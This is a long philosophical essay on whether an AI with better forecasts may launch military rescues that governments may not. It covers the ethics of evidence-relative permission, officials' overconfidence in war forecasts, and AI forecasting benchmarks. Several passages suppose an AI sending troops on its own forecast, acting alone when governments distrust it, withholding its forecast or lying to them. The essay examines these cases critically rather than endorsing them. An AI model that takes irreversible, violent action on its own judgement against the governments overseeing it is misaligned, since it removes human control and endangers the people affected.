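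Objectivists, who think the facts decide, usually answer that giving B would be wrong but Jill wouldn't deserve blame for it. This answer works in simpler cases. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review of a later book by Zimmerman, describes a doctor who doesn't know whether penicillin will cure her patient or poison him. She can say she doesn't know what she ought to do, and play it safe. Jill can't say this about B, because she knows B isn't the best drug. If she is an objectivist, she has to choose something she believes is wrong.

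If Jill believes that she ought not to give B, and she acts on her beliefs about what she ought to do, she has to gamble with her patient's life. Kiesewetter considers this decisive, but the reviewer doesn't, since a conscientious person might accept a small wrong for fear of committing a much worse one. Kiesewetter's argument is stronger as an account of how to decide, and an intervener has to decide before it knows the outcome. The fact-relative sense is still useful for judging afterwards what went wrong.

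### The argument from better evidence

Now suppose that a pharmacist recognises drug A as the cure. She may give it, although Jill would be reckless to do the same. With Littlejohn's payoffs she doesn't even need to be certain, because A is a better choice than B once the chance that it is the cure exceeds about 93%. The drug and the patient are the same, and only the evidence differs. An AI could claim that it has the same advantage over a government:

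1. Whether an act is permissible depends on the evidence of the agent who does it.
2. The AI's evidence about the intervention is much better than any government's.
3. So the AI may carry out interventions that would be wrong for a government.

In the worked example, the AI may send the troops on its forecast of 90%, but the government may not send the same troops on its forecast of 50%. The first two premises can also forbid the AI from doing something a government may do, if the government's forecast is above the threshold and the AI's is below it.

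### Do the facts alone decide?

If objectivists are right, the first premise is false. On this view, a government may launch a rescue that would in fact succeed, whatever chance of success its staff estimate. The AI is better at recognising which interventions are permissible, but it has no permission that governments lack. About one in ten of the rescues it launches on a 90% forecast would fail, and launching those would be wrong, though excusable.

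The AI should not follow the rule an objectivist might suggest, of going ahead whenever an intervention is probably permissible on the facts. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) shows why with the example of a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so very probably she ought, in light of all the facts, to speed through. She still shouldn't, because a collision would be so much worse than a delay. Similarly, if the harm weight were 7 instead of 2, the rescue would need about a 97% chance of success. At 90% it would very probably succeed, and a successful rescue would be proportionate, but it would still be wrong to try.

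### Evidence that the victims can assess

One could also accept that evidence decides but deny that it should be the intervener's evidence. Littlejohn says Zimmerman's theory privileges the agent's perspective and not the victim's. Zimmerman thinks we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, rather than a right that they not harm us, and he measures the risk by the agent's evidence. The militia never threatened the farmers across the border. On any evidence that the farmers or their government can examine, the rescue has a 50% chance of success and is disproportionate. On Zimmerman's theory, whether the farmers have a right against the AI's attack depends on data and calculations they have never seen. Someone could object that force must be justifiable to the people it harms, on evidence they can assess, and that telling them an AI has done the calculations does not justify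 it.

Zimmerman accepts a similar result for courts, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On his theory, an innocent person has no right to be acquitted if a prosecutor honestly presents strong evidence against them. The reviewer finds this "bracing, though not implausible". Unlike the farmers, though, the defendant hears the case and can answer it.

Requiring evidence that the victims can assess would lead to more deaths. If the AI's 90% forecast is accurate, each refusal to act in a case like this loses an expected 5,800 lives, the 7,200 saved minus the 1,400 killed. The villagers could also demand a justification from an intervener that knew it could probably save them and did nothing. The harm weight already reflects the farmers' stronger claim by counting each of their deaths twice. Requiring that every victim be able to assess the evidence would also rule out much ordinary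 military action, because governments rely on secret intelligence and technical estimates. A weaker requirement, that somebody acting for the farmers be able to examine the evidence, is more plausible.

Another way to protect the victims is to require a higher standard of proof for killing. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, considers a threshold like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" and concludes that it faces insurmountable obstacles. He thinks it more promising to fit moral constraints on killing into decision theory, which weighs outcomes by their probability. The worked example does this simply, using the harm weight as the constraint.

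Even if the AI's own evidence makes its attack permissible, it may owe something to the people it harms. In Littlejohn's example, Mustard cooks dinner for his new neighbour Plum with mushrooms that he has good evidence are safe, but they poison her. Another neighbour, White, is equally ill from food poisoning that Mustard didn't cause. Mustard has enough medicine for one of them. Littlejohn thinks that Mustard has a stronger duty to help Plum, and that Zimmerman's theory can't explain why, because Mustard did nothing wrong given his evidence. Similarly, if the AI's rescue fails, the farmers' families would have a claim on the AI that other bereaved families don't.

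### Is the AI's evidence better?

"Better evidence" could mean more information or a better reading of the same information. If the AI has satellite images that nobody else has, the second premise is true. But suppose the AI and the staff have the same reports and the AI reasons better. Then the reports support 90%, and the staff have misread them. If permission depends on all the evidence an agent has, the government may launch the rescue too, and the AI has no special permission. Kiesewetter takes a person's available evidence to be the facts she would take into account if she used her rational capacities properly. So it matters whether the staff could have reached 90% by being more careful, or whether that would take abilities no human has.

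Zimmerman later changed his theory in response to a case by Holly Smith, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes. Harry must choose now between three treatments, any of which might cure his patient. With the first, the patient might lose a foot; with the second, his left hand; and with the third, his right hand, which would be worst. Harry's evidence implies exact probabilities, but he hasn't worked them out. A reliable colleague tells him that the first treatment isn't the best one on those probabilities. Zimmerman thinks Harry should still choose it, because Harry can't tell which of the other two is better. Zimmerman concludes that only the evidence an agent has made use of counts.

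This revision helps the AI, because its extra reasoning can now give it a permission that the staff lack. But it has the odd consequence that thinking longer changes an agent's obligations rather than revealing them. An AI could therefore change what it may do by choosing how long to analyse its data, although Zimmerman can say that the AI is often obliged to look further.

The AI also needs evidence of its own reliability. Littlejohn shows why with a case in which a doctor can give her patient a fairly good drug, B (+40). Her old statistics professor offers two others, one that cures quickly (+80) and one that kills slowly (−200). He sets her a probability problem and promises that if she solves it, he will tell her which drug cures. If she gets it wrong, he will still name a drug, but will mentally toss a coin to decide whether to tell the truth. She answers 75%, and he names drug A.

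Her answer is correct, so a perfect reasoner with her information would know that A is the cure. But Littlejohn thinks someone who isn't good at mathematics would be crazy to rely on her own answer. On his payoffs, giving A is better than giving B only if the chance that she solved the problem correctly is above about 71%. To decide, she needs to know how often she gets such problems right.

Suppose the AI's 90% forecast comes from a long chain of reasoning that might contain a mistake, and the chance of success is 90% if the reasoning is sound but only 20% if it is not. The AI then needs to be about 61% sure that its reasoning is sound for the combined chance to reach 62.5%. If unsound reasoning merely left the chance at the staff's 50%, the AI would need to be only about 31% sure. A well-calibrated 90% would already include this doubt, but the AI can include it accurately only if it knows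 how often its forecasts about wars are right, which is difficult to test.

The AI's confidence can't settle whether an intervention is permissible. Littlejohn worries that if an agent's confidence in its abilities helped to determine its obligations, overconfident agents would be told to do what they shouldn't. The AI also can't show that it forecasts better than governments by counting how often it disagrees with them. Elga (2007) considers it absurd to conclude that you are better than an adviser by counting your disagreements and assuming that she made most of the mistakes. An AI that disagreed with every foreign ministry would still need some independent check of who was right.

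Finally, the second premise is plausible only for evidence about facts. Zimmerman's theory also takes account of an agent's evidence about values, and Littlejohn objects to this. He imagines a father who denies his daughter a vaccine that also protects against a sexually transmitted virus, because the father wants fear of disease to deter her from premarital sex. Littlejohn thinks the man fails as a father, whatever his perspective on right and wrong. If the AI could also rely on its own view of the harm weight, it could set the weight at 1 instead of 2 and lower its threshold to 42% without forecasting any better.

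### What happens when the AI announces its forecast

The AI can share its forecast, which then becomes evidence for others too. Kiesewetter holds that what an agent ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she acts. If Jill's adviser knows that C is the cure, he can truthfully tell her that she ought to give C, because his advice gives her the evidence before she acts. Similarly, a government that hears the AI's forecast and has good reason to trust it may launch the rescue itself. The AI is then no longer permitted to do anything that the government isn't.

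How far the staff should move from 50% depends on how the AI's ability and information compare with theirs. If they have good reason to think it is much better at such forecasts and has taken account of everything they know, they should adopt its 90%, because their own estimate adds nothing. If they have reason to think it is only about as good as they are, they should give both opinions the same weight under Elga's "equal weight view". Simple averaging gives 70%, which is still above the threshold. But if the staff know something the AI doesn't, such as a secret promise by the militia's patron to send troops against any intervener, they should tell the AI and see whether its forecast changes.

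All this assumes that the AI is honest. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that an adviser's word may not give the listener knowledge if she has good reason to think him ill-informed or malevolent, and she might even take it as evidence for the opposite. The government can do the same calculation as the AI. If the chance of success is 90% when the AI is both competent and honest, and 20% when it isn't, the government needs to be about 61% sure that the AI is both. Jill would need to be about 93% sure that her adviser had named the right drug, because she has a safe drug that is almost as good as the cure. The government has no such option, since 8,000 villagers die if nobody intervenes.

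Suppose Jill doesn't trust her adviser. According to Kiesewetter, if she has no good reason for distrust, she ought to give C, because the evidence available to her supports it. If her distrust is justified, she ought to give the safe drug, and an adviser who says otherwise is mistaken. Kolodny and MacFarlane disagree because they think an adviser who knows the facts is rational to believe that the agent ought to act on them.

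Their example of ten trapped miners also shows that the distinction between the agent's evidence and the facts is too simple. The miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, nobody knows which, and there are enough sandbags to keep the flood out of only one shaft. The rescuers think that leaving both open will certainly drown one miner, while blocking the wrong shaft will drown all ten. An adviser who doesn't know where the miners are either, but knows more about water, sees that blocking A is now the choice that is sure to drown only one, and tells them to do it. The rescuers' evidence doesn't support this, and neither do the full facts, which favour blocking B if the miners are there and leaving both shafts open if they are in A. The AI's 90% estimate is likewise better than the staff's evidence, but it isn't a fact about the outcome. Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret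 "ought" in such cases. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (Caso, 2026) begins from Kolodny and MacFarlane's claim that an "ought" is always relative to some body of information.

If Kiesewetter is right, the argument from better evidence gives the AI a special permission mainly when governments have good reason not to believe it, or when there is no time to tell them. The AI can't gain this permission by keeping its forecast secret. Kiesewetter considers a bystander who knows the cure and refuses to tell Jill. Jill ought to give the safe drug, but the bystander ought to share what he knows. An AI that could share its evidence and chose not to would be in the same position.

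Trusting a forecaster can be dangerous even when the trust is justified. In a case from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, you ask a better-informed guru which of two options to take. On Zimmerman's theory, whatever the guru answers will be true, even if he perversely recommends the disastrous option, because his answer changes what you are justified in believing. The theory would likewise oblige a government that was justified in trusting the AI to act on its forecast, even if the AI were lying. If the government attacked as a result, we could still say the attack was wrong relative to the facts, which is a good reason to keep Parfit's fact-relative sense of "wrong".

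If governments justifiably distrust the AI and it acts alone, both sides in the resulting fight may be acting permissibly. The AI sends in its troops because, on its evidence, the rescue has a 90% chance of success. The farmers' government, whose evidence supports a 50% chance, sees a disproportionate attack that will kill its citizens, and it may be justified in using force to stop it. The AI would also have to count the deaths from that fighting, and its 90% forecast would be accurate only if it had allowed for the government's resistance.

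## How far intervening states overestimate their chances

In the last example the government's staff gave the rescue a 50% chance of success, while the AI gave it 90%. Scholars disagree about whether real governments also tend to underestimate their chances. Many political psychologists think that leaders go to war because they exaggerate their chances. Other writers think that officials learn to hedge, because a confident mistake can end their careers, and so miss opportunities to do good. If governments usually overestimate their chances, the success condition needs a safety margin, and a better forecaster would mostly advise them not to intervene. If they usually underestimate them, a better forecaster would mostly find rescues that governments wrongly reject.

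### What officials think they know

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest study of officials' judgement. Between 2015 and 2023 Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials at the NATO Defense College, the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest worked for bodies such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. More than 90% of most classes took part, so the sample isn't just people who enjoy forecasting.

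Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Together they made 63,130 judgements. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but they were much too confident. Even when they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

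Friedman compared them with two other groups. One was 775 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one of the War College classes. The other was more than 2,000 members of the public recruited to forecast world events for a study called the Good Judgment Project.

| Stated chance | True among officials' answers | True among Mechanical Turk answers | True among Good Judgment Project forecasts |
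|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials did about as badly as the online workers. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters did much better, though they answered different questions, which may have been easier.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved their scores by making every answer less certain.

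They were also biased towards false positives, meaning that they tended to believe false statements. Friedman tested this by asking half of a class for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110%, and it was above 100% for 244 of them. One explanation is that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

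This matters for the success condition because planners usually ask whether an operation will succeed. Suppose one team, asked whether the rescue will succeed, says 70%, and another, asked whether it will fail, says 40%. The answers add up to 110%, as in Friedman's surveys. With a harm weight of 2, the rescue in the worked example needs a 62.5% chance of success. The first team's estimate meets that threshold, but the second team's implies a 60% chance of success, which falls short, so the army's decision would depend on how the question was worded. Friedman recommends that analysts assign probabilities to several possible outcomes instead of testing a single hypothesis.

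Training helped a little. Friedman gave 689 officials a text that described how overconfident earlier classes had been and took two minutes to read on average. Another 643 took the survey without it. The officials who read the text scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, and almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. Friedman takes this as a sign that the bias is treatable. But 0.274 is still worse than 0.25, and because each official took only one survey, nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

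The study has two relevant limits. It measured quick intuitions, not the judgement of a staff that has worked on a plan for weeks, and most of the statements were about present facts, not the future. About 2,500 of the answers were forecasts, such as whether Iraqi forces would retake Ramadi or Mosul within six months. The officials were even more overconfident in these forecasts, although Friedman cannot rule out that the forecasting questions were harder.

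He argues that intuitions matter anyway, because first impressions anchor later analysis and leaders often decide in a hurry. It is unclear whether a ministry's procedures reduce the bias, since groups can correct their members' errors or make them worse. The questions he quotes are also about world affairs in general, not a plan the official helped to write. Officials might be more overconfident about their own plan because they are proud of it, or less overconfident because of the work they put into it.

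### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies' forecasts can help show whether careful work removes the bias. The best results come from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' internal drafts gave each forecast a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10. In one, they gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

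The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Their main error was underconfidence, so events they called likely happened even more often than they predicted. They were most underconfident about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policy makers.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains this. The analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager and to sceptical readers, whereas experts in academic studies know their answers will be anonymous. Friedman's officials were in much the same position as those experts.

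However, the Canadian study left out most of what an intervening government needs to know. Of the 3,881 judgements in the reports, 15% were conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", and Mandel and Barnes did not score them. A forecast that 5,000 troops would stop a militia is conditional on sending the troops. The analysts were also forecasting what other countries would do, so they had no stake in the events. Their record is evidence that a government can forecast foreign affairs well, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a government judges its own plans.

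Mandel and Barnes also left out forecasts that were too vague to score. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number, and in about 20% of the rest nobody could say clearly whether the event had happened. When they added these groups back one at a time, counting the vague forecasts as 50%, the Brier score rose only to between 0.09 and 0.10, so the exclusions don't explain the good result.

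Stastny and Lehner (2018) found the opposite error in American reports. Their study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, used 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between 2012 and 2014. Each report expressed the consensus of analysts from several agencies and gave its forecasts in words. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them and estimated the probability that each forecast implied.

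The reports predicted far too many events. Of the 24 events that the readers took the reports to rate about 70% likely, a third happened. Of the 22 rated about 50% likely, two happened. An internal prediction market, in which intelligence staff bet points on the same questions, was more accurate but also overestimated the chances of events. Of the 15 events it put at about 70%, four happened.

The readers' numbers may not be what the reports' authors meant. In 22 of the 83 cases with more than one reader, two readers' estimates for the same forecast were at least 50 points apart. The researchers had also turned many vague sentences into precise questions. A report might warn of "widespread fighting" between two groups, and the question might be whether at least 100 of their members would die within a week. A forecast of fighting can be reasonable even if the fighting never reaches that level.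 But the readers' estimates were no more accurate on the 28 questions that kept the reports' loose wording, so the added precision probably isn't the main reason the estimates were inaccurate. Stastny and Lehner think their questions were unusually hard.

Nuclear intelligence shows that the same institution can make both good and bad forecasts. Miller (2021) examined American assessments made between 1957 and 1966 of whether foreign countries wanted nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of the assessments he could test were correct, but the early ones were poor. His *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* reports how many predictions came true at each level of confidence.

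| Stated chance | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 of 17 | 25 of 33 |
| 95% | 4 of 5 | 9 of 11 |
| 100% | 6 of 14 | 29 of 31 |

In the 1950s the analysts mostly erred by predicting that countries would seek the bomb when they did not, but by 1960 they had almost stopped making this mistake. Miller tests several explanations and concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures. New spy satellites mostly watched countries other than those where the forecasts improved. The share of correct assessments rose from 56% to 92% between 1958 and 1960, while the number of 1957 members still on the board that supervised the analysts did not change. Vaguer language does not explain the improvement either, because vague assessments were slightly more common in the 1950s.

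The nuclear analysts assessed many of the same countries every year or two, with largely the same people in charge. Few governments carry out enough rescues to learn from this kind of practice, and the officials who planned one rescue have often left office before the next.

### Confidence and the decision to attack

These studies measure what officials and analysts believe, but not whether overconfident people are more likely to use force. Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested this in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). Volunteers predicted how well they would do, then played national leaders who could choose to attack in a simulated conflict. On average, players expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more. Testosterone was related to players' expectations across the whole group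 but not within either sex, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from other differences between men and women.

Johnson and his colleagues measured a slightly different kind of overconfidence from Friedman. They tested whether players overestimated their own ability, whereas Friedman tested whether people are too certain about any statement. A cautious general can overrate his army and still attach sensible probabilities to everything else. The wargame is closer to an intervener's decision, but its players were volunteers who risked nobody's life. It shows that confidence and aggression can go together, but not how large the effect is in a cabinet.

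### Kosovo, Iraq and Kyiv

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo is the best case for comparing an intervener's forecasts with the results, because it was a humanitarian intervention and NATO's leaders said a lot in public. In a letter to Congress, reprinted in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1999), President Clinton wrote that the air strikes were meant to show Serbian leaders that NATO was serious, to deter "an even bloodier offensive" against civilians and, if necessary, to damage the Serbian military's capacity to harm the people of Kosovo.

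American leaders expected the bombing campaign to be short. On 24 March 1999, the day it began, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said on television that its aim was achievable "within a relatively short period of time", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Verbatim Special*. NATO officials had just widened the goals, and the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Broadens Its Battle Strategy* reported that this might prolong the strikes "for days or weeks". A chapter published by Brookings (2016) also describes the campaign as expected to be brief and meant to force the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic back to negotiations.

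Milosevic held out for 78 days. On the 36th day of bombing, Clinton hinted that it might go on into July, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo* (1999). *Catalogue of Confusion*, a critical paper published during the war by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited a UN figure of more than 750,000 refugees since the bombing began and concluded that the campaign had already failed to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe. After Milosevic conceded, Serbian troops withdrew and Kosovo received self-rule under international supervision, as Zimmer recounts in *Words Bring Bombs*.

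Albright was wrong about the duration, and the strikes did not deter the offensive. But NATO did get Serbian forces out, which Albright was describing as the goal by 20 April. Giving the campaign a 70% chance of success on 24 March would have been wrong by the aims in Clinton's letter but right by the aims of a month later. Sierra Leone has the same problem, since the result there also depended on when we judge it.

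Some forecasts about Kosovo were too pessimistic. According to Balkan Witness' *The Path to Crisis*, much of the American intelligence community doubted that NATO would stay united even for as long as it had by then. Milosevic also expected the allies to fall out, and he probably would have been more willing to settle if he had known they would stay united. NATO overestimated how quickly bombing would work, and Milosevic overestimated his chance of outlasting it. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, and many think it is a common cause of war.

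NATO had also chosen a method that was less likely to work. An American options paper, released by the Clinton Library (2026), judged that ground operations were more likely to succeed but would carry significant risks and probably lead to a long commitment. On the night the bombing began, Clinton told Americans that he did not intend to send troops to fight a war in Kosovo. In a case like this, the expected chance of success can be low because the intervener limits the risk to its own soldiers, and a better forecast would not change that. The paper gave no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how large it judged the difference to be.

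Four days before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney said he expected the fighting to last weeks rather than months. He was right about the Iraqi army, since Baghdad fell in three weeks. But American troops stayed until the end of 2011, and most of the deaths came after the government had fallen. Friedman cites research showing that senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that stabilising the country would be easy.

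Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq War, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the British government had underestimated the consequences of the invasion despite explicit warnings, and that its planning for Iraq after Saddam Hussein was wholly inadequate. The inquiry rejected Tony Blair's claim that the difficulties were impossible to know in advance, because officials had identified the risks of internal strife, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion. It reported that at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, had died by July 2009.

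Iraq is therefore weak evidence that governments can't foresee the consequences of war, because the forecasts existed and leaders gave them too little weight. A better forecaster would have helped only if those leaders had listened to it or if it had made the decision itself.

The failure also involved deaths after the victory, which are easy to leave out of the calculation. In the worked example, a government in this position would have been right that it could defeat the militia but wrong about how many people would die afterwards. It could make that mistake even with a good estimate of its chance of victory.

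The best-known error of 2022 was underestimating Ukraine's ability to defend itself. In early February, according to press reports, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February, failed to take the city and withdrew from the area around it by early April. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency later told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight, and that this had been a bad assessment.

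American officials underestimated Ukraine's chances and so overestimated Russia's, which means their error was not simply underconfidence. But the same error would lead an intervener to reject a rescue that might work. If it expects the local defenders to collapse in three days, it will rate its own chance of success very low, because its troops would have nobody left to help. People's willingness to fight for their homes may be one of the hardest things for any forecaster to estimate.

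Kosovo is the only humanitarian intervention among these three. The United States and Britain justified invading Iraq mainly by the weapons of mass destruction they believed it had, but it had none. Ending Saddam Hussein's brutality was an additional argument, but no mass killing of the kind the Commission's just cause criterion requires was under way or imminent in 2003. Russia said it was protecting people from genocide, but there was no genocide. We should be careful about drawing conclusions about rescues from wars of other kinds, because rescuers may have smaller aims than conquerors and less to lose by giving up.

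### Why the record is hard to score

Two of these three wars went worse for the attacker than its leaders had predicted, and the third, Kosovo, took longer. These cases don't show how often governments overestimate their chances, because they are well known partly for their wrong forecasts. Historians write less about short interventions that went as planned. When a government is too pessimistic and decides not to intervene, there is no outcome to compare with its forecast, so the most important kind of underconfidence hardly appears in the record.

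Even a government with no bias will look overconfident, because it launches only the operations it thinks are likely to succeed. Suppose that every rescue it considers has a 60% chance of success, and that its staff estimate 75% half of the time and 45% the other half, so they are right on average. With a harm weight of 2, the government acts only if the estimate is at least 62.5%, so it launches only the rescues its staff put at 75%. Of those, 60% succeed. A historian would conclude that the staff overestimate by 15 points. Every rescue launched would also have been disproportionate, because its true chance of success was below 62.5%. A forecaster with the same average but errors under 2.5 points would have rejected all of them.

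Leaders also have reasons to say things they don't believe. Albright may have believed her prediction of a short campaign, or she may have wanted to reassure the public. Two days after the strikes began, RFE/RL's *Yugoslavia* (1999) reported that NATO was prepared for a sustained campaign, and that General Wesley Clark, its commander, had said the attacks would continue as long as needed. Clark's statement could have been a revised forecast or a threat to Milosevic. Speeches are poor evidence of what a cabinet thought its chances were, and governments keep most of their private estimates secret.

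Private estimates can be just as hard to score if they're in words. In 1961 a review for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the planned Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba's chance of success at about 30%. The Chiefs' written advice to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable, and the landing was a disaster.

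A numerical estimate would have been easier to check and harder to misread, but it would not have prevented overconfidence. When Friedman had some officials use standard phrases instead of percentages, the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

Proportionality compares the results of intervening with those of not intervening, and historians also can't say how many people the Serbian army would have expelled from Kosovo if NATO had done nothing. So the evidence about overconfidence is much better for general knowledge, and for predictions about other countries, than for the forecasts that proportionality and chance of success depend on.

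### An error of this size in the worked example

Suppose that a government's staff give the rescue a 90% chance of success. As before, the rescue is then easily proportionate at a harm weight of 2, because it is expected to save 7,200 villagers and cause deaths that count as 2,800. Now suppose that the staff are as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey, and that the true chance is 57%. The rescue is then expected to save 4,560 villagers and cause 2,720 deaths, which count as 5,440. It is therefore disproportionate, but the government could not have known this from the staff's report.

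Even statements that the officials rated at 95% were true only 62% of the time, just below the 62.5% that the rescue needs. A government whose staff were this overconfident would have to insist on an estimate above 95%, and would therefore reject nearly every rescue they proposed. With a harm weight of 1, the rescue passes whether its chance of success is 57% or 90%. Overconfidence matters most when the harm weight is high or the margin is small.

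These figures only illustrate the size of the effect. The 57% comes from quick answers to questions that were mostly about present facts, and it would have been higher if Friedman had chosen easier statements. It would be wrong to replace a real government's estimate of 90% with 57%.

The Canadian results would call for the opposite correction. On the scale that Mandel and Barnes worked out for that group of analysts, a forecast of 60% should be read as 75%. If a government's staff were equally underconfident and gave the rescue a 60% chance, the government would refuse, since 60% is below the threshold. But at the true chance of 75%, the rescue would be proportionate, because it would save an expected 6,000 villagers and cause 2,000 deaths, which count as 4,000. Refusing would result in an expected net loss of 4,000 lives.

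A government can't correct its estimates just by assuming that states are overconfident. Mandel and Barnes warn other intelligence organisations not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying the accuracy of their past forecasts. According to Friedman, most national security bureaucracies don't collect the data they would need to do this.

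## How well AI systems forecast and where forecasting stops

AI systems' forecasts are easier to check than governments' forecasts, because since 2024 researchers have been asking AI systems about future events and scoring the answers later. By the end of 2026 the best systems were forecasting about as well as the best people on these questions. But an intervener has to answer different kinds of questions, and parts of the future may be impossible for any forecaster to predict.

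### AI systems and superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing contest, with 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. A program writes half of them, the "dataset" questions, by filling templates from databases of share prices, economic statistics and violent events in conflicts. The other half, the "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. AI developers submit a probability for each question before anyone knows the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that no system can therefore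 have seen the answer in its training data.

The Forecasting Research Institute converts Brier scores into an index on which 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for always answering 50%. It adjusts for question difficulty because the superforecasters and the newest AI systems have answered entirely different questions. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead, equivalent to about a year of progress for AI systems, and extrapolated that AI systems would match them in November 2026.

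AI systems drew level with the superforecasters sooner than that. The top system in July, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model examine their reasoning before it settles on a probability. The institute tested whether this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, which means that if they were, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, since a small real gap might show up only after many more questions.

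Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these the better test of human-like skill, because many of them concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up past data. It cautions that the margins of error overlap so much that the results suggest parity rather than an AI lead. It also notes that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical link between their questions and the new ones gets less reliable with time.

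### Old forecasts and borrowed prices

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison sets constantly improving machines against a single set of forecasts from people who mostly worked alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters, it argues, do best in teams that discuss and revise. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight people answered each question on average, whereas even a basic client commission gets at least sixteen. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the main point and has promised a new round with superforecasters.

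The other complaint is that some systems may just copy the market price that comes with each market question. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, and its explanations cited market prices as a main source.

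*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, examined how much AI systems add to those prices. It compared 527 entries with the market, and 442 were significantly less accurate. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, which was needed because a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the 2024 superforecasters came closest. Tested separately, each beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Those separate tests are fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis began.

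The comparison slightly disadvantaged the entrants because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price they received and a little more accurate. Submitting the older price would earn an index score of about 71. Cassi's system scored almost six points higher than that and the superforecasters almost five, but three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than copying the older price.

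Dominus also used runs in which the institute put the same questions to its own baseline models with and without the market price. Without the price, their median score was 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, they scored 68.1, still below the 71 they could have scored by copying it. These models lacked the search tools that the best entrants use, so the result is weak evidence about Cassi's system. But it matters a lot to an intervener, because nobody runs a busy market on whether 5,000 troops would stop a militia in a border province. A system that owes its accuracy to other people's bets would lose that accuracy on such a question.

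### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids both problems. It gives the same new questions to its ten "Pro" forecasters and to AI bots, and hides the Pros' answers from the bots. It then compares the Pros as a team with a team of the ten best bots. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened, and these scores are averaged over all the questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists every season so far.

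| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

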